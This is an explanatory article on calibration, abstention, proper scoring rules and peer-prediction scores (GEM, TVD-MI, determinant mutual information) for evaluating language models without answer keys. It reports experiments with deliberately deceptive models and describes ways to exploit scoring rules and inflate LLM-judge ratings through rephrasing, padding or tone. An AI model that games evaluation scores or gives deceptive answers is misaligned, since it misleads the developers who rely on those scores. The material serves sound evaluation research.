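| 99% for the same half, 1% for the rest | No | 0.531 | 0.098 | −0.677 | 0.30 | −0.50 |

The third model is overconfident, because it is right only 90% of the time when it says 99%. A reader who has learned what its numbers mean gets as much information from it as from the second model, just as she could correct for the sender who always adds 0.12 to the quality of a mattress. But a reader who takes the 99% literally will rely on answers she should have checked.

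Some training seems to move models from the second row towards the third. In the four families that Moon tested, training on human or simulated preferences raised overconfidence on multiple-choice questions by about 9 percentage points, while accuracy hardly changed. Rescaling the probabilities with a single fitted number for each model removed most of the difference, so the probabilities still distinguished better answers from worse ones.

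Moon also produced a near-perfect example of the first row by accident. He trained OLMo 3 7B to state its confidence more accurately, and two of the three trained copies gave a confidence of 29% for about 99% of their answers. The average Brier loss fell by 0.30 because the original model had given near-certain confidence for almost every answer, but the new numbers were useless for deciding which answers to trust.

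### Comparing choices with the model's own confidence

A model can score low under a penalty for wrong answers because it can answer few questions correctly or because it answers and abstains at the wrong times. To separate the two, researchers can compare its choices with the best choices given its confidence. They make the model answer every question, grade the answers, and then measure its confidence in each one, for example by asking in a new conversation whether the answer is correct and recording the probability it gives to "true". These probabilities are often too high, so the researchers adjust them using questions with known answers. The optimal policy is to answer whenever the adjusted confidence, p, is above the threshold t.

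On the scale where abstaining earns t, departing from this policy lowers the expected score by the distance between p and t. A model that is 60% sure loses 0.15 on average by answering when t is 0.75, and 0.10 by abstaining when t is 0.5.

Moon made this comparison for the 12 small models, using the prompt with the "I abstain" line. The scores in the table are differences from the score for always abstaining, on the scale where abstaining earns t.

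| Threshold | Questions answered: model / optimal policy | Accuracy of those answers: model / optimal policy | Score: model / optimal policy | Score with perfect selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7% / 46% | 82% / 71% | 0.025 / 0.092 | 0.237 |
| 0.75 | 9% / 17% | 84% / 82% | 0.008 / 0.012 | 0.119 |
| 0.9 | 8% / 4% | 81% / 89% | −0.005 / 0.001 | 0.047 |

At a threshold of 0.5, the models lost most of the available score by answering too few questions. When Moon made the optimal policy answer the same number of questions as the models, its advantage over them was too small to distinguish from zero, so the models weren't clearly worse at choosing which questions to answer. No decision rule can close the gap between the optimal policy and perfect selection, because that gap measures how often the models' confidence was wrong.

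The policy is "optimal" only if the confidences are adjusted correctly. When Moon fitted the adjustment on one set of trivia questions and applied it to another, at a threshold of 0.75 the policy scored lower than always abstaining. The choice of grader also matters, because small models often avoid a question without explicitly abstaining.

A prompt can also have a model compare its confidence with a threshold as part of its answer. In *When Should LLMs Abstain?*, Şenol (2026) had 11 models, including GPT-5.5, list the facts that a question depends on and rate their confidence in each. A model answered only if the average rating was at least 0.9. On 817 questions about common misconceptions, wrong answers fell from 13.1% to 8.9%, and the models still answered 87.6% of the questions.

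About 69% of these abstentions were on questions that the models would otherwise have got right. By calculation, the method improves the overall score only if a wrong answer loses at least twice as many points as a right one earns, which corresponds to a confidence threshold of about two thirds. At a threshold of 0.9, the abstentions were justified on average, because a 69% chance of being right is below the threshold.

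### Training on scoring rules

If models don't apply a threshold when asked, developers can try to train them to. Moon trained OLMo 3 7B to answer only when its adjusted confidence was above the stated threshold, using thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9. The model then answered 31% of questions at 0.5 but only 17% at 0.3, though it should have answered more at the lower threshold. After training on four thresholds instead of two, it did answer more at lower thresholds, with 64% answered at 0.3, 27% at 0.5 and 5% at 0.75. But when Moon added "Keep your reply to a few words" to the prompt at 0.75, the model answered 93% of the questions.

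Developers could also reward a model directly with a proper scoring rule, but a rule that is proper for a fixed answer can be exploited if the model also chooses the answer. Under the Brier score alone, a model can get a perfect score by giving an answer that is certainly wrong and stating 0% confidence. Adding one point for a right answer prevents this. If an answer has probability p of being right, its best expected reward is then p − p(1 − p) = p², which is highest for the answer most likely to be right. Adding a point doesn't fix the logarithmic rule. A model whose best answer has a 20% chance of being right has an expected reward of about −0.30 if it gives that answer and states 20% confidence, but 0 if it gives a certainly wrong answer and states 0% confidence.

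One way around the problem is to leave the answering model unchanged and train a separate selector to decide which answers to show. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues did this with Qwen3-14B in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026). They trained the selector with the logarithmic rule on 8,000 answers marked right or wrong, and tested it at thresholds of 0.65 and 0.85. On the TriviaQA test, the selector showed answers to 30.9% of questions, and 14.5% of those answers were wrong, compared with 20.2% and 23.0% for a filter based on the original model's adjusted confidence.

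They also used reinforcement learning to train the model itself, with a reward of 1 − t for a right answer, −t for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. This brought no consistent improvement, but the comparison is uneven because the reinforcement learning used only 504 questions and the selector used 2,000. The selector's gains didn't fully carry over to a second set of questions, NQ-Open, where it beat the filter but scored below a system that always abstains.

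## Scoring answers when nobody knows the truth

Scoring rules like these need an answer key, but much of what people ask language models to write, such as a review of a research paper, has none. Developers may also want to test a model on questions they can't answer themselves. Peer prediction, which Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser proposed for rating sites, uses a second respondent's answer in place of the key. Two people or models see the same material and answer separately, and each earns a score for how much its answer improves a prediction of the other's.

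Suppose Ann and Bob each buy the same model of mattress and rate it "good" or "bad". One customer in ten has a bad experience. Faults tend to affect whole batches, so if Ann's experience is bad, the chance that Bob's is bad too rises to 30%. If hers is good, it falls to about 8%. Before reading Ann's rating, the site predicts that Bob will write "bad" with a probability of 10%. It reads her rating and changes the prediction to 30% or 8%. When Bob's rating arrives, the site compares the logarithmic scores of the two predictions:

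Ann's score = ln(new probability of Bob's rating) − ln(old probability of Bob's rating)

If both write "bad", Ann earns ln(0.3/0.1) = 1.10. If she writes "bad" and he writes "good", she earns ln(0.7/0.9) = −0.25.

If Ann's mattress was bad, she expects a score of 0.3 × 1.10 − 0.7 × 0.25 ≈ 0.15 for saying so and −0.06 for writing "good".

Truth-telling is an equilibrium because the logarithmic rule is proper. Ann's expected score is highest when the site's new prediction matches her own belief about Bob, and her true rating produces that match. This requires Ann, Bob and the site to have a shared prior, meaning they agree on how common bad experiences are and how strongly one predicts another. If Ann thought her bad mattress was a fluke and still put Bob's chance of a bad one at 10%, she would expect a score of −0.12 from writing "bad" and almost exactly 0 from writing "good", so she would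 hide her experience.

The two experiences must also be related. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026) points out that otherwise a respondent who always gives the same answer does at least as well as an honest one. It adds that truth-telling is only one of many equilibria, and that uninformative ones can produce scores just as high. In the mattress example, those scores can be far higher. If Ann and Bob both write "bad" about every mattress, each scores 1.10 every time, compared with an average of 0.018 for honest raters, and neither gains by switching to "good".

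### Paying for shared information

The site overpaid because it kept treating "bad" as evidence after the word had stopped meaning anything. If it bases its predictions on how Ann and Bob actually behave, a rating that never changes doesn't help predict the other rating, so it earns nothing. Honest ratings still earn an average of 0.018 nats, the mutual information between the two ratings.

Mutual information is a natural payment because of a theorem called the data-processing inequality. If X is what Ann experienced, Y is Bob's rating and f is anything she might do to her answer before sending it, then

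I(f(X); Y) ≤ I(X; Y)

Changing an answer without new knowledge can't increase the information it shares with someone else's answer. Anyone who had Ann's original answer could make the same change, so the changed answer can't predict Bob's rating better than the original. For example, if she reports only half of her bad experiences as bad and the rest as good, the shared information falls from 0.018 to 0.008 nats.

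The inequality holds whatever Bob does. In *Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step*, Robertson and Koyejo (2025) use this to argue that honesty is a best strategy for each respondent regardless of what the others do, a stronger property than equilibrium. Honesty isn't always the only best strategy, since a consistent relabelling earns the same score and every strategy earns zero against a peer whose answers carry no information. The inequality also covers only changes to the information a respondent already has, so it doesn't rule out padding an answer with details that a peer is likely to mention.

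None of this requires Ann and Bob to make independent errors. Independence matters when someone wants to treat the score as evidence of truth, because if two respondents are connected only by the mattress, anything their answers have in common must come from it.

### Two scores for free text

A researcher can count how often ratings of "good" and "bad" occur together, but two models will almost never write the same 300-word review. For reviews like these, the researcher can use a language model to estimate the probabilities instead of counting.

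Xu, Schoenebeck and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking LLMs' Judgments with No Gold Standard*, do this with a score called GEM, the Generative Estimator for Mutual Information. It compares a candidate answer with a reference answer to the same task, which can be another model's answer or an ordinary human review:

GEM = ln P(reference | candidate) − ln P(reference)

An evaluating model assigns a probability to each successive token (a word or part of one) in the reference. Multiplying these probabilities gives the probability of the whole text. The researchers calculate this with and without the candidate in the prompt. If the candidate raises the probability from 0.05 to 0.2, the score is ln(0.2/0.05), or 1.39 nats. Real reviews have tiny probabilities, but only the ratio matters. The score is negative if the candidate makes the reference harder to predict. The average score over many tasks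 estimates the mutual information.

Two reviews can also predict each other for uninteresting reasons, such as a similar style, so the researchers first have a language model rewrite both in a standard form. A variant called GEM-S adds a synopsis of the task, such as the paper's abstract, to both prompts, so a reviewer who merely paraphrases the abstract would score low. If the abstract alone raises the reference's probability to 0.16 and the candidate then raises it to 0.2, GEM-S gives only ln(0.2/0.16) = 0.22 nats.

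Xu and colleagues prove that, given enough tasks, a candidate whose answers are a noisier version of another's can't outscore it by more than a small error. The proof requires the evaluating model's probabilities to be close to the true ones, which they acknowledge is a strong assumption. In their experiments, GEM's scores correlated with human ratings about as well as a GPT-4o judge's did. Larger models within a family also tended to write higher-scoring reviews.

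Robertson and Koyejo's score, TVD-MI, needs no probabilities. They show a language model two answers and ask whether both seem to concern the same source. Some pairs do, and the researchers make the others by shuffling answers to different sources. The score is

true-positive rate + true-negative rate − 1

If the model recognises 80% of the genuine pairs and 70% of the shuffled ones, its score is 0.8 + 0.7 − 1 = 0.5. A model that always replies "same source" scores 0, because it gets every genuine pair right and every shuffled pair wrong.

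The name refers to total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. Here one set describes genuine pairs and the other shuffled pairs. The best possible classifier would score exactly this distance, and any other would score less, so a weak evaluating model underestimates how much two answers share.

Robertson and Koyejo tested TVD-MI on ten datasets covering translation, summarisation and peer review. For each dataset, about 30 versions of GPT-4o mini followed different instructions, some faithful and others lazy or misleading. They then measured how often a pair of faithful answers outscored a pair with one faithful and one lazy or misleading answer, where 50% would be chance. TVD-MI's rate was 70% to 77% on the nine translation and summarisation datasets but only 54% on peer review. The same model acting as a quality judge,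 with access to the source, averaged 66% over all ten datasets, compared with 73% for TVD-MI.

### The determinant score

When the answers are multiple choice, a researcher can estimate mutual information by counting them, but the usual estimate is too high in small samples. *Limits of Finite-Sample Dependence Measures under Data Processing Inequality* (2026) explains that no formula can remove this error completely with a fixed number of questions. The error is a bigger problem when the estimate determines a payment than when it is only a measurement, because a respondent might be able to earn more by exploiting the error.

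Kong (2019), in *Dominantly Truthful Multi-task Peer Prediction with a Constant Number of Tasks*, avoids the problem with a different measure, determinant mutual information. For yes–no questions, it starts with a table of how often both respondents said yes (a), only the first did (b), only the second did (c), and neither did (d). The determinant of the table is

ad − bc

The researcher splits the questions into two batches, calculates a determinant for each, and multiplies the two determinants to get the score. If the first batch of ten has counts of 4, 1, 1 and 4, its determinant is 15. If the second has counts of 3, 2, 1 and 4, its determinant is 10, and each respondent scores 150. Someone who says yes to everything leaves the last two counts in each batch at zero and scores zero.

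On average, this product is exactly proportional to the square of the true determinant, so the small-sample error disappears. The score needs only two respondents and at least twice as many questions as options, which means at least four for yes–no questions. Aznag, Bowers and colleagues (2026) prove in *Sample Complexity of Peer Prediction* that no useful measure of this kind works with three questions, and that the determinant is the only one that works with four or five.

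Unlike the original version of peer prediction, Kong's method doesn't require a shared prior. But it assumes that the questions are of a similar kind and that each respondent uses the same strategy for all of them. A chatbot that is honest about everything except its owner's products would violate the second assumption.

Four questions are enough to make the score right on average, but far too few to make it reliable. In the mattress example, with only four questions, Ann would receive nothing about 99.6% of the time, even if she and Bob were both honest.

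The determinant can also be zero when answers are informative. Suppose a customer can choose "soft", "medium" or "firm" but writes "medium" for both medium and firm mattresses. One column of the table is empty, so the determinant is zero, the same as for babbling. The vague messages in most cheap-talk equilibria would score zero for the same reason. Aznag and colleagues describe a measure based on the quadratic score that doesn't have this flaw. It needs fewer than three questions on average, although the number varies.

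The three scores need different kinds of access, as the table shows. None requires a look inside the models under evaluation.

| Score | Type of answer | What the researcher needs |
|---|---|---|
| GEM | Free text | An evaluating model that gives the probability of a chosen text |
| TVD-MI | Free text | Ordinary replies from any evaluating model |
| Determinant mutual information | Multiple choice | The answers alone, on at least twice as many similar questions as options |

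Robertson and Koyejo note that companies are inconsistent about offering token probabilities through their services. Researchers who use GEM may therefore have to run an open model themselves.

### Peer prediction with a weak evaluator

A developer with a very capable model may have no equally capable judge to check it. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) tests whether a small model can use peer prediction to evaluate a much larger one.

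Their method gives each model under evaluation a turn as the source, whose answer is scored, and as the target, whose answer a separate expert model predicts. The researchers show the expert three earlier questions with both models' answers, attributed to two students called Alice (the source) and Bob (the target), followed by a new question and Alice's answer. They record the probability the expert gives to Bob's actual answer, then repeat this without Alice's answers. The source's score is the difference in log probability, as in GEM, summed over all targets and experts. The method can also score the experts for accurate predictions, which gives them a reason to be honest too.

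Qiu and colleagues prove that if all the models share a prior, universal honesty is an equilibrium, and no other equilibrium gives any of them a higher expected score. They also prove that if the models' priors differ but come from a common distribution, honesty is still approximately an equilibrium as long as there are enough models and experts.

The second theorem can require a very large number of models and experts. It depends on limits on how strongly any two answers are related and how far the models' priors differ. With both limits set at 1 nat, four possible answers, a tolerance of 0.1 nats and 95% confidence, the formula requires about 1,500 models and as many experts. Free-text answers would need many more. The training experiment used four models and one expert, so its success is an empirical result that the theorem doesn't guarantee.

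#### Repairing a deceptive model

In that experiment, the researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. They then trained it on 120,000 pairs of answers to prefer the answer in each pair with the higher peer prediction score. The expert was SmolLM-135M, about a sixtieth the size of the Llama model. The questions came from standard tests in 85 subjects, and the researchers used the answer keys only to measure the result.

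The training recovered most of the lost accuracy and worked better than training on ratings from an LLM judge, even one with 7 billion parameters. This is impressive for such a small expert, but the conditions were favourable. Only one of the four copies of Llama that supplied the answers had instructions to deceive, so most answers were honest. The damaged model also presumably retained most of the facts. The experiment therefore shows that training on the score can restore honest reporting, but not that it can give a model knowledge its peers lack.

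#### Comparison with LLM judges

To compare peer prediction with judges more broadly, the researchers prompted some copies of the same model to answer honestly and others to give false but extremely convincing answers. They checked how well each score identified the honest copies. LLM judges did worse than random guessing when the deceptive model was 5 to 20 times their size, probably because the false answers misled them. Peer prediction still worked when the size gap was more than 100-fold. It also became more reliable as the gap grew, which the researchers call inverse scaling.

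They explain this with the example of a juror who hears from an informant. A lie damages her predictions much more if she can't work out the case alone and has to rely on the testimony. If she can work it out, she gains little from the testimony, so it hardly matters whether the informant is honest.

The pattern is less regular in the detailed results. When the 0.36B version of SmolLM was the expert for two copies of Qwen2.5-3B, the honest copy outscored the deceptive one on 80% of questions. With Qwen2.5-3B itself as the expert, the share fell to 54%, as the explanation predicts. But with the larger Qwen2.5-7B as the expert, it rose to 75%. When the 3B model was the expert for two copies of the 7B model, the honest copy outscored the deceptive one on only 44% of questions, worse than chance.

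In these two-model contests, if the expert's probabilities were exact, Alice's answer would help predict Bob's by the same ratio as Bob's would help predict Alice's, so they would earn equal scores from each other. An honest copy can therefore beat a deceptive one only because the expert's predictions are imperfect. The theorems don't explain why those imperfections should favour honesty.

Finding deceptive answers differs from finding correct ones, so the researchers also measured how closely each score correlated with correctness for four models of 0.5 to 8 billion parameters.

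| Size of expert or judge (parameters) | Peer prediction | LLM judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0.135B | 0.099 | 0.035 |
| 0.36B | 0.098 | −0.014 |
| 0.5B | 0.195 | −0.024 |
| 1B | 0.046 | 0.120 |
| 3B | −0.042 | 0.185 |
| 7B | −0.160 | 0.238 |

Peer prediction worked better than judges with small evaluators but worse with large ones. The best judge beat the best expert, so a judge is probably the better choice when one is available that is about as capable as the models under evaluation. With a 7B expert, higher peer prediction scores were associated with wrong answers.

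Correlations with a right-or-wrong outcome tend to be low even for a good score. Averaging by subject raised the correlation between score and accuracy to 0.50. The correlation was about 0.8 in mathematics and biology, close to zero in the humanities, and −0.56 in general knowledge.

Peer prediction also takes more computation than using a judge. Qiu and colleagues estimate that it takes 20 to 80 hours of processor time for 37,000 questions with two 8B models and a 7B expert, compared with 10 to 30 hours for a judge to rate one 8B model.

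### Peer elicitation games

*Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) uses the determinant score to improve answers without retraining any model. A generator model answers a question, and three discriminator models each label the answer correct or incorrect. The discriminators earn determinant scores based on how their labels relate to one another's, and the generator earns a point when its answer fits the majority's verdict. Over ten rounds, an algorithm adjusts the probabilities of each model's responses to favour those that score higher.

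The design addresses a problem with an earlier method, the consensus game, which rewards a generator and a single discriminator for agreeing. If the generator gives a wrong answer, the discriminator may get a higher reward for approving it than for reporting the error.

The three discriminators, all with about 7 billion parameters, reached 87.0% by majority vote on ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult school science questions, compared with 78.0% for the best alternative method. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, they reached 70.7%, compared with 60.0%. These margins are partly due to weaker models lowering the other methods' majority votes. Before the game, the strongest discriminator alone scored 82.9% and 62.7%, so the gain over using that model was about 4 and 8 percentage points. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level questions with four options each, the game raised accuracy to only 22.5%,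 below the 25% expected from guessing.

The determinant payments are non-negative only on average, although Chen and colleagues say they are never negative. In a small sample, one batch can have a positive determinant and the other a negative one, making the payment negative. A more important assumption is that the discriminators' judgements are independent once the truth is fixed. Chen and colleagues consider this natural because the models run separately.

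### When the peers share a mistake

Models that run separately can still have learned the same falsehood. Companies train their models on much of the same text, so two honest models may both repeat a popular myth. Each answer then predicts the other very well, and we can't tell from a score based on shared information whether the answers agree because they are true or because the models learned from the same text.

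This can greatly affect the score. Suppose a peer answers yes–no questions with 80% accuracy, and the right answer is yes half the time. The table shows what four other models would score when compared with this peer. The figures are original calculations.

| Model compared with the peer | Accuracy | Agreement with the peer | Mutual information (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes exactly the same errors | 80% | 100% | 0.693 |
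| Makes independent errors | 80% | 68% | 0.066 |
| Makes fewer, independent errors | 95% | 77% | 0.154 |
| Always right | 100% | 80% | 0.193 |

The model that shares all the peer's errors scores more than three times as high as the one that is always right. This doesn't contradict the theorems, which guarantee only that a model can't gain by misreporting what it believes. It becomes a problem when a developer uses the score to decide which model is more accurate, or trains a model to increase it.

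Shared errors are common in practice. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions and found that when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Choosing at random among the three wrong options would give 33%. In a second dataset of 349 models, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% at random. Some of this agreement probably comes from wrong options that would tempt people too, but it affects a peer prediction score in the same way.

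#### Would more varied peers help?

One reply is to compare each model with many different peers. Suppose the example above had ten peers with 80% accuracy, and a model shared all its errors with one of them and none with the other nine. It would average 0.129 nats, less than the 0.193 for a model that is always right. Qiu and colleagues argue similarly for large and diverse pools.

But this works only if most of the errors are independent. Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company, or with the same architecture, made more similar errors. More accurate models did too, even when their companies and architectures differed. The problem may therefore get worse as models improve, and choosing peers from several companies solves only part of it.

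On this kind of exam, agreement between varied models is still reasonable evidence that an answer is correct, though the choice of peers matters. *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (2026) tested this on five models, comparing each model's agreement with two large peers from other families to its agreement with itself over repeated attempts. For Mistral 7B, a correct answer had an 82% chance of getting a higher agreement score than a wrong one when the score came from the two peers, and a 70% chance when it came from repeated attempts. For Llama 3 8B, the figures were 81% and 76%. Phi-3-mini gained nothing from the peers. For Qwen2.5-7B, the two large peers helped, but a typical pair of peers brought no significant improvement.

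#### Would the expert already expect the mistake?

Peer prediction rewards a source's answer for improving an expert's prediction of a target's answer, not for agreement itself. An expert that knows a common myth already expects the target to repeat it. If reading the source's answer raises the probability it assigns to this from 0.95 to 0.99, the source's reward is only ln(0.99/0.95) = 0.04 nats. If an expert unfamiliar with the myth goes from 0.3 to 0.8, the reward is 0.98 nats. By this reasoning, a knowledgeable expert rewards common falsehoods less. However, Qiu and colleagues found that small, less knowledgeable experts are often better at catching deliberate deception.

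When two models summarise a new article, the names and figures their summaries share most likely come from the article, whereas when they answer a general question from memory, what they share may come entirely from their training. This is one reason to trust Robertson and Koyejo's results on summaries more than a similar score on factual questions. But Robertson and Koyejo warn that their method measures information shared with other models, not correctness, since two models can misread an article in the same way.

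The objection also applies to LLM judges. Kim and colleagues found that a judge overestimates the accuracy of models weaker than itself, because it accepts wrong answers that match its own. The effect was often larger when the judge and the model came from the same company. They recommend checking a judge against questions with known answers, and the same precaution would make sense for peer prediction.

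#### Experiments with deceptive majorities

Qiu and colleagues tested whether their method just rewards resemblance to the majority. In one experiment, they used equal numbers of honest and deceptive models from three families, and small experts could still distinguish the honest models from the deceptive ones. Another experiment used four copies of Llama 3.1 8B with a 7B expert. A single deceptive copy scored lower than the honest ones, but when two or three copies were deceptive, they scored higher.

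A much smaller expert, with 0.36 billion parameters, did better. It scored the honest copies higher when one or two of the four were deceptive, and gave mixed results when three were. Even then, a copy that switched from honesty to deception while the others stayed the same usually lowered its own score. So a deceptive group can outscore an honest minority, although a member of that group would on average raise its score by becoming honest.

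These experiments are the closest available test of the objection, but they don't settle it. Models told to deceive may each make up a different false answer, whereas models with similar training can sincerely give the same false answer, which should make them better at predicting one another. This problem might explain the negative correlation in general knowledge, though Qiu and colleagues suggest that the weaker results outside science and mathematics come from differences between the models' priors.

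A more direct test would use questions to which most models are known to give the same wrong answer. The researchers could then compare the scores of the few models that answer correctly with those of the majority, using both experts that believe the wrong answer and experts that don't.

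## Testing whether a score can be gamed

The proofs behind peer prediction concern the true amount of information two answers share. A developer has only an estimate of that amount, usually from another language model. If she ranks or trains models by the estimate, she rewards anything that raises it. That could include padding or a change of tone, so she needs to know what besides better answers raises the estimate.

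Some of GEM's creators later proposed a standard set of tests for scores that compare an answer with a reference answer to the same task (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2026, *Scoring Rules! Statistical and Strategic Alignment for Text Evaluation Metrics*). They argue that such a score should agree with human ratings, fall when an answer loses content, and not rise when someone rewrites an answer without adding content.

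### How the tests work

The researchers test agreement with people by calculating the rank correlation between the scores and human ratings of the same answers. For the other two tests, they alter every answer in a dataset and compare the average score before and after.

Their simplest way to remove content is to delete every other sentence. In a subtler version, a language model then fills the gaps using only the sentences that remain, so the text looks complete but has lost much of its content. They also replace answers with "surface reports". For a peer review, the surface report is a new review written by a model that has seen only the paper's abstract.

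The researchers try to raise the score without adding content. They append the same empty sentences to every answer, have a model rephrase each answer, or change its tone. One rewrite hedges every claim, so "the method is effective" becomes "the method may have some merit". Another exaggerates, turning "a reasonable approach" into "a groundbreaking contribution".

A score passes a degradation test only if it falls by a statistically significant amount, but it passes a manipulation test unless it rises by a statistically significant amount. Noise therefore makes the manipulation tests easier to pass. A score that returned random numbers would pass nearly all the manipulation tests and fail nearly all the degradation tests, so the two results need to be read together.

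### Results on seven datasets

The researchers used seven datasets: three of peer reviews, two of summaries and two of answers to questions. Four of them had numerical human ratings. In the table, agreement is the average correlation over those four, calculated from the published figures.

| Score | Agreement with people | Degradations missed (of 37) | Manipulations that raised the score (of 30) |
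|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini as judge | 0.48 | 5 | 19 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 as judge | 0.47 | 4 | 18 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 as judge | 0.44 | 5 | 20 |
| GPT-4o-mini as judge | 0.42 | 10 | 26 |
| GEM | 0.30 | 5 | 7 |
| Statement-by-statement score | 0.28 | 3 | 0 |
| TVD-MI | 0.14 | 15 | 0 |

LLM judges agreed most closely with people, but more than half of the manipulations raised the judges' ratings. The statement-by-statement score, a new variant of TVD-MI, did best on the other two tests. It used Claude Haiku 4.5 to compare texts, and the same model's ratings were easy to inflate when it acted as a judge. The difference therefore comes from the task the researchers gave the model, not from their choice of model.

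Xu and colleagues call the new score's agreement with people competitive, which seems generous. On medical questions, its correlation of 0.23 was within the judges' range of 0.21 to 0.32, but on one set of student reviews it was 0.20, compared with 0.46 to 0.54 for the judges.

TVD-MI also resisted every manipulation, but it missed 15 degradations, so its resistance is partly due to insensitivity. When the researchers deleted every other sentence from one set of student reviews, the average TVD-MI score fell by only 0.05 standard deviations, too little to distinguish from zero. The statement-by-statement score fell by 0.25 and GEM by 0.46.

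#### What inflates a judge?

GPT-4o-mini's ratings of the same student reviews rose by 0.52 standard deviations after plain rephrasing. They also rose by 0.52 when the rewrite exaggerated the claims, 0.74 when it hedged them, 0.50 when it made the review more negative and 1.09 when it made it more positive. Opposite changes in tone all raised the ratings, so much of the increase probably comes from the polish a language model adds to a student's prose.

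Rewarding polish is a mistake if the score is supposed to measure information. Otherwise it's debatable, since a clearer review is more useful to its reader. Human ratings don't settle the matter, because people can be fooled in similar ways. Xu and colleagues' 2024 paper on GEM cites an experiment in which adding meaningless text to reviews raised the scores that human evaluators gave them.

#### Are surface reports worse?

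The new statement-by-statement score missed three degradations, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, the best judge, missed four. All of these misses involved surface reports. The two differed on only one test, where the new score marked down conference reviews written from the abstract alone and Sonnet didn't. The new score therefore has only a small advantage over Sonnet in detecting degradations.

For the question-answering datasets, Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote the surface reports from the question alone. Sonnet rated these answers higher than the originals, by 0.69 standard deviations on one dataset and 1.18 on the other. Xu and colleagues consider this a serious failure, but the new answers may be better than the originals, since a capable model can often answer a medical question without further material. The result is more convincing for summaries, where the model saw only the start of the article and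 Sonnet's ratings still rose by 0.28.

### How the statement-by-statement score works

TVD-MI asks a language model whether two whole answers seem to concern the same source. The new score instead has a model break the reference answer into individual claims, then asks of each one whether the candidate answer supports it. It does the same with reference answers to other tasks, usually four of them, and subtracts:

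score = share of the matching reference's claims supported − average share of the unrelated references' claims supported

Suppose a reference review of a research paper makes five claims, such as that the experiments use too little data. If a candidate review supports four of them, a share of 0.8, and also supports a tenth of the claims in reviews of other papers, it scores 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7.

Empty sentences support no claims, so they add nothing to the score. Generic praise such as "the paper is well written" may match a claim in the right reference, but it is about as likely to match claims in the unrelated references, and subtracting those matches cancels the gain.

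Counting claims also makes the score more sensitive to missing content. Half a review is usually enough to identify the paper, so the TVD-MI result often stays the same after the deletions, but the number of supported claims is likely to fall.

But the score splits only the reference into claims, so it doesn't check the candidate's own claims. A reviewer who supported the same four claims and added several false ones could still score 0.7, as long as the additions didn't contradict the rest.

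Robertson and Koyejo's results show that TVD-MI has a similar weakness. They had a model summarise news articles while hinting at conspiracies that weren't in the text. These summaries averaged 0.62, compared with 0.70 for faithful summaries and 0.64 for ones written by people. Peer reviews that misreported a paper's experimental results scored 0.893, almost as high as the 0.901 for faithful reviews. An LLM judge did even worse on the news articles, giving the conspiratorial summaries 0.70 and the human ones 0.23, although it could see the articles.

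### Earlier attacks on GEM and TVD-MI

In 2024, Xu and colleagues ran an earlier version of these tests on human reviews of 300 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference. The table shows how much the average score changed, in standard deviations.

| Change to the review | GEM | GPT-4o as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Delete every other sentence | −0.40 | −1.29 |
| Delete sentences and fill the gaps | −0.31 | −0.42 |
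| Replace with a review based on the abstract | −0.19 | +0.72 |
| Rephrase with GPT-4o | −0.06 | +0.19 |
| Rephrase with Llama 3.1 | −0.11 | +0.10 |
| Add empty sentences | −0.06 | +0.11 |

GEM passed all six tests. The judge reacted more strongly to deleted sentences, but it preferred reviews by a model that had read only the abstract, and all three manipulations raised its ratings.

GEM did less well on reviews from ICLR 2026, where five of the six manipulations in the newer study raised its score. Rephrasing added only 0.07 standard deviations, compared with 0.17 for GPT-5-mini as a judge and 0.25 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Xu and colleagues suggest that their rephrasing was a stronger test because the new instructions let the model reorganise the review, which made it easier to match with the reference. A small change to a manipulation can therefore make a score fail a test it had passed.

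Robertson and Koyejo attacked TVD-MI with cruder changes to the text. They altered summaries of Reddit posts by switching the case of letters at regular intervals, adding a fixed run of Xs, or inserting short tags in one of two patterns. They then checked how often faithful pairs still outscored pairs with a lazy or misleading summary (the area under the curve).

| Score | Before the attacks | Range over the four attacks |
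|---|---|---|
| TVD-MI | 0.77 | 0.71–0.76 |
| Judge that sees the original post | 0.66 | 0.54–0.67 |
| Score based on token probabilities, like GEM | 0.69 | 0.55–0.62 |

A judge that wasn't given the post stayed close to chance, at 0.46 to 0.51. TVD-MI had part of its lead over the better judge before any attack, but it also lost less under attack. Its largest drop was about 0.07, compared with 0.12 for the judge. The attacks were run on only one dataset, so their results are weaker evidence than the newer tests.

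TVD-MI's average score also rose under all four attacks, by 0.03 to 0.11, and three of these increases were larger than their margins of error. An increase shared by every model doesn't matter much for ranking, but it could matter a great deal in training, because a model that learned to use such an attack would receive a higher reward.

### Why the guarantee is only approximate

By the data-processing inequality, changing an answer without new knowledge can't increase the information it shares with a reference. Xu and colleagues work out how much of this protection remains when the score is only an estimate. Suppose the average score is within e of the true information, both for the original answers and for every manipulated version. Then

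score after manipulation ≤ true information after manipulation + e

≤ true information before manipulation + e

≤ score before manipulation + 2e

A manipulation can therefore raise the score by up to 2e. For example, let e be 0.1. Suppose the original answers share 0.50 units of information but score 0.40, while the manipulated answers share 0.48 units but score 0.58. The manipulation raises the score by 0.18 even though it destroys 0.02 units of information. A manipulation is sure to lower the score only if it destroys more than 0.2 units.

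The proof holds only if e covers every manipulation someone might try. The researchers warn that e may be large for text unlike what the evaluating model normally handles. Training could make this worse, since it favours whatever text the score overrates.

Even on ordinary text, estimates of the same quantity can disagree widely. The researchers tried two formulas for Shannon mutual information, using probabilities from the same model, Llama 3.1 8B. On one set of student reviews, scores from the formula used in GEM had a correlation of 0.475 with human ratings. Scores from the other had a correlation of −0.355, so it tended to give higher scores to reviews that people rated lower. A developer therefore can't trust a score merely because its formula estimates mutual information.

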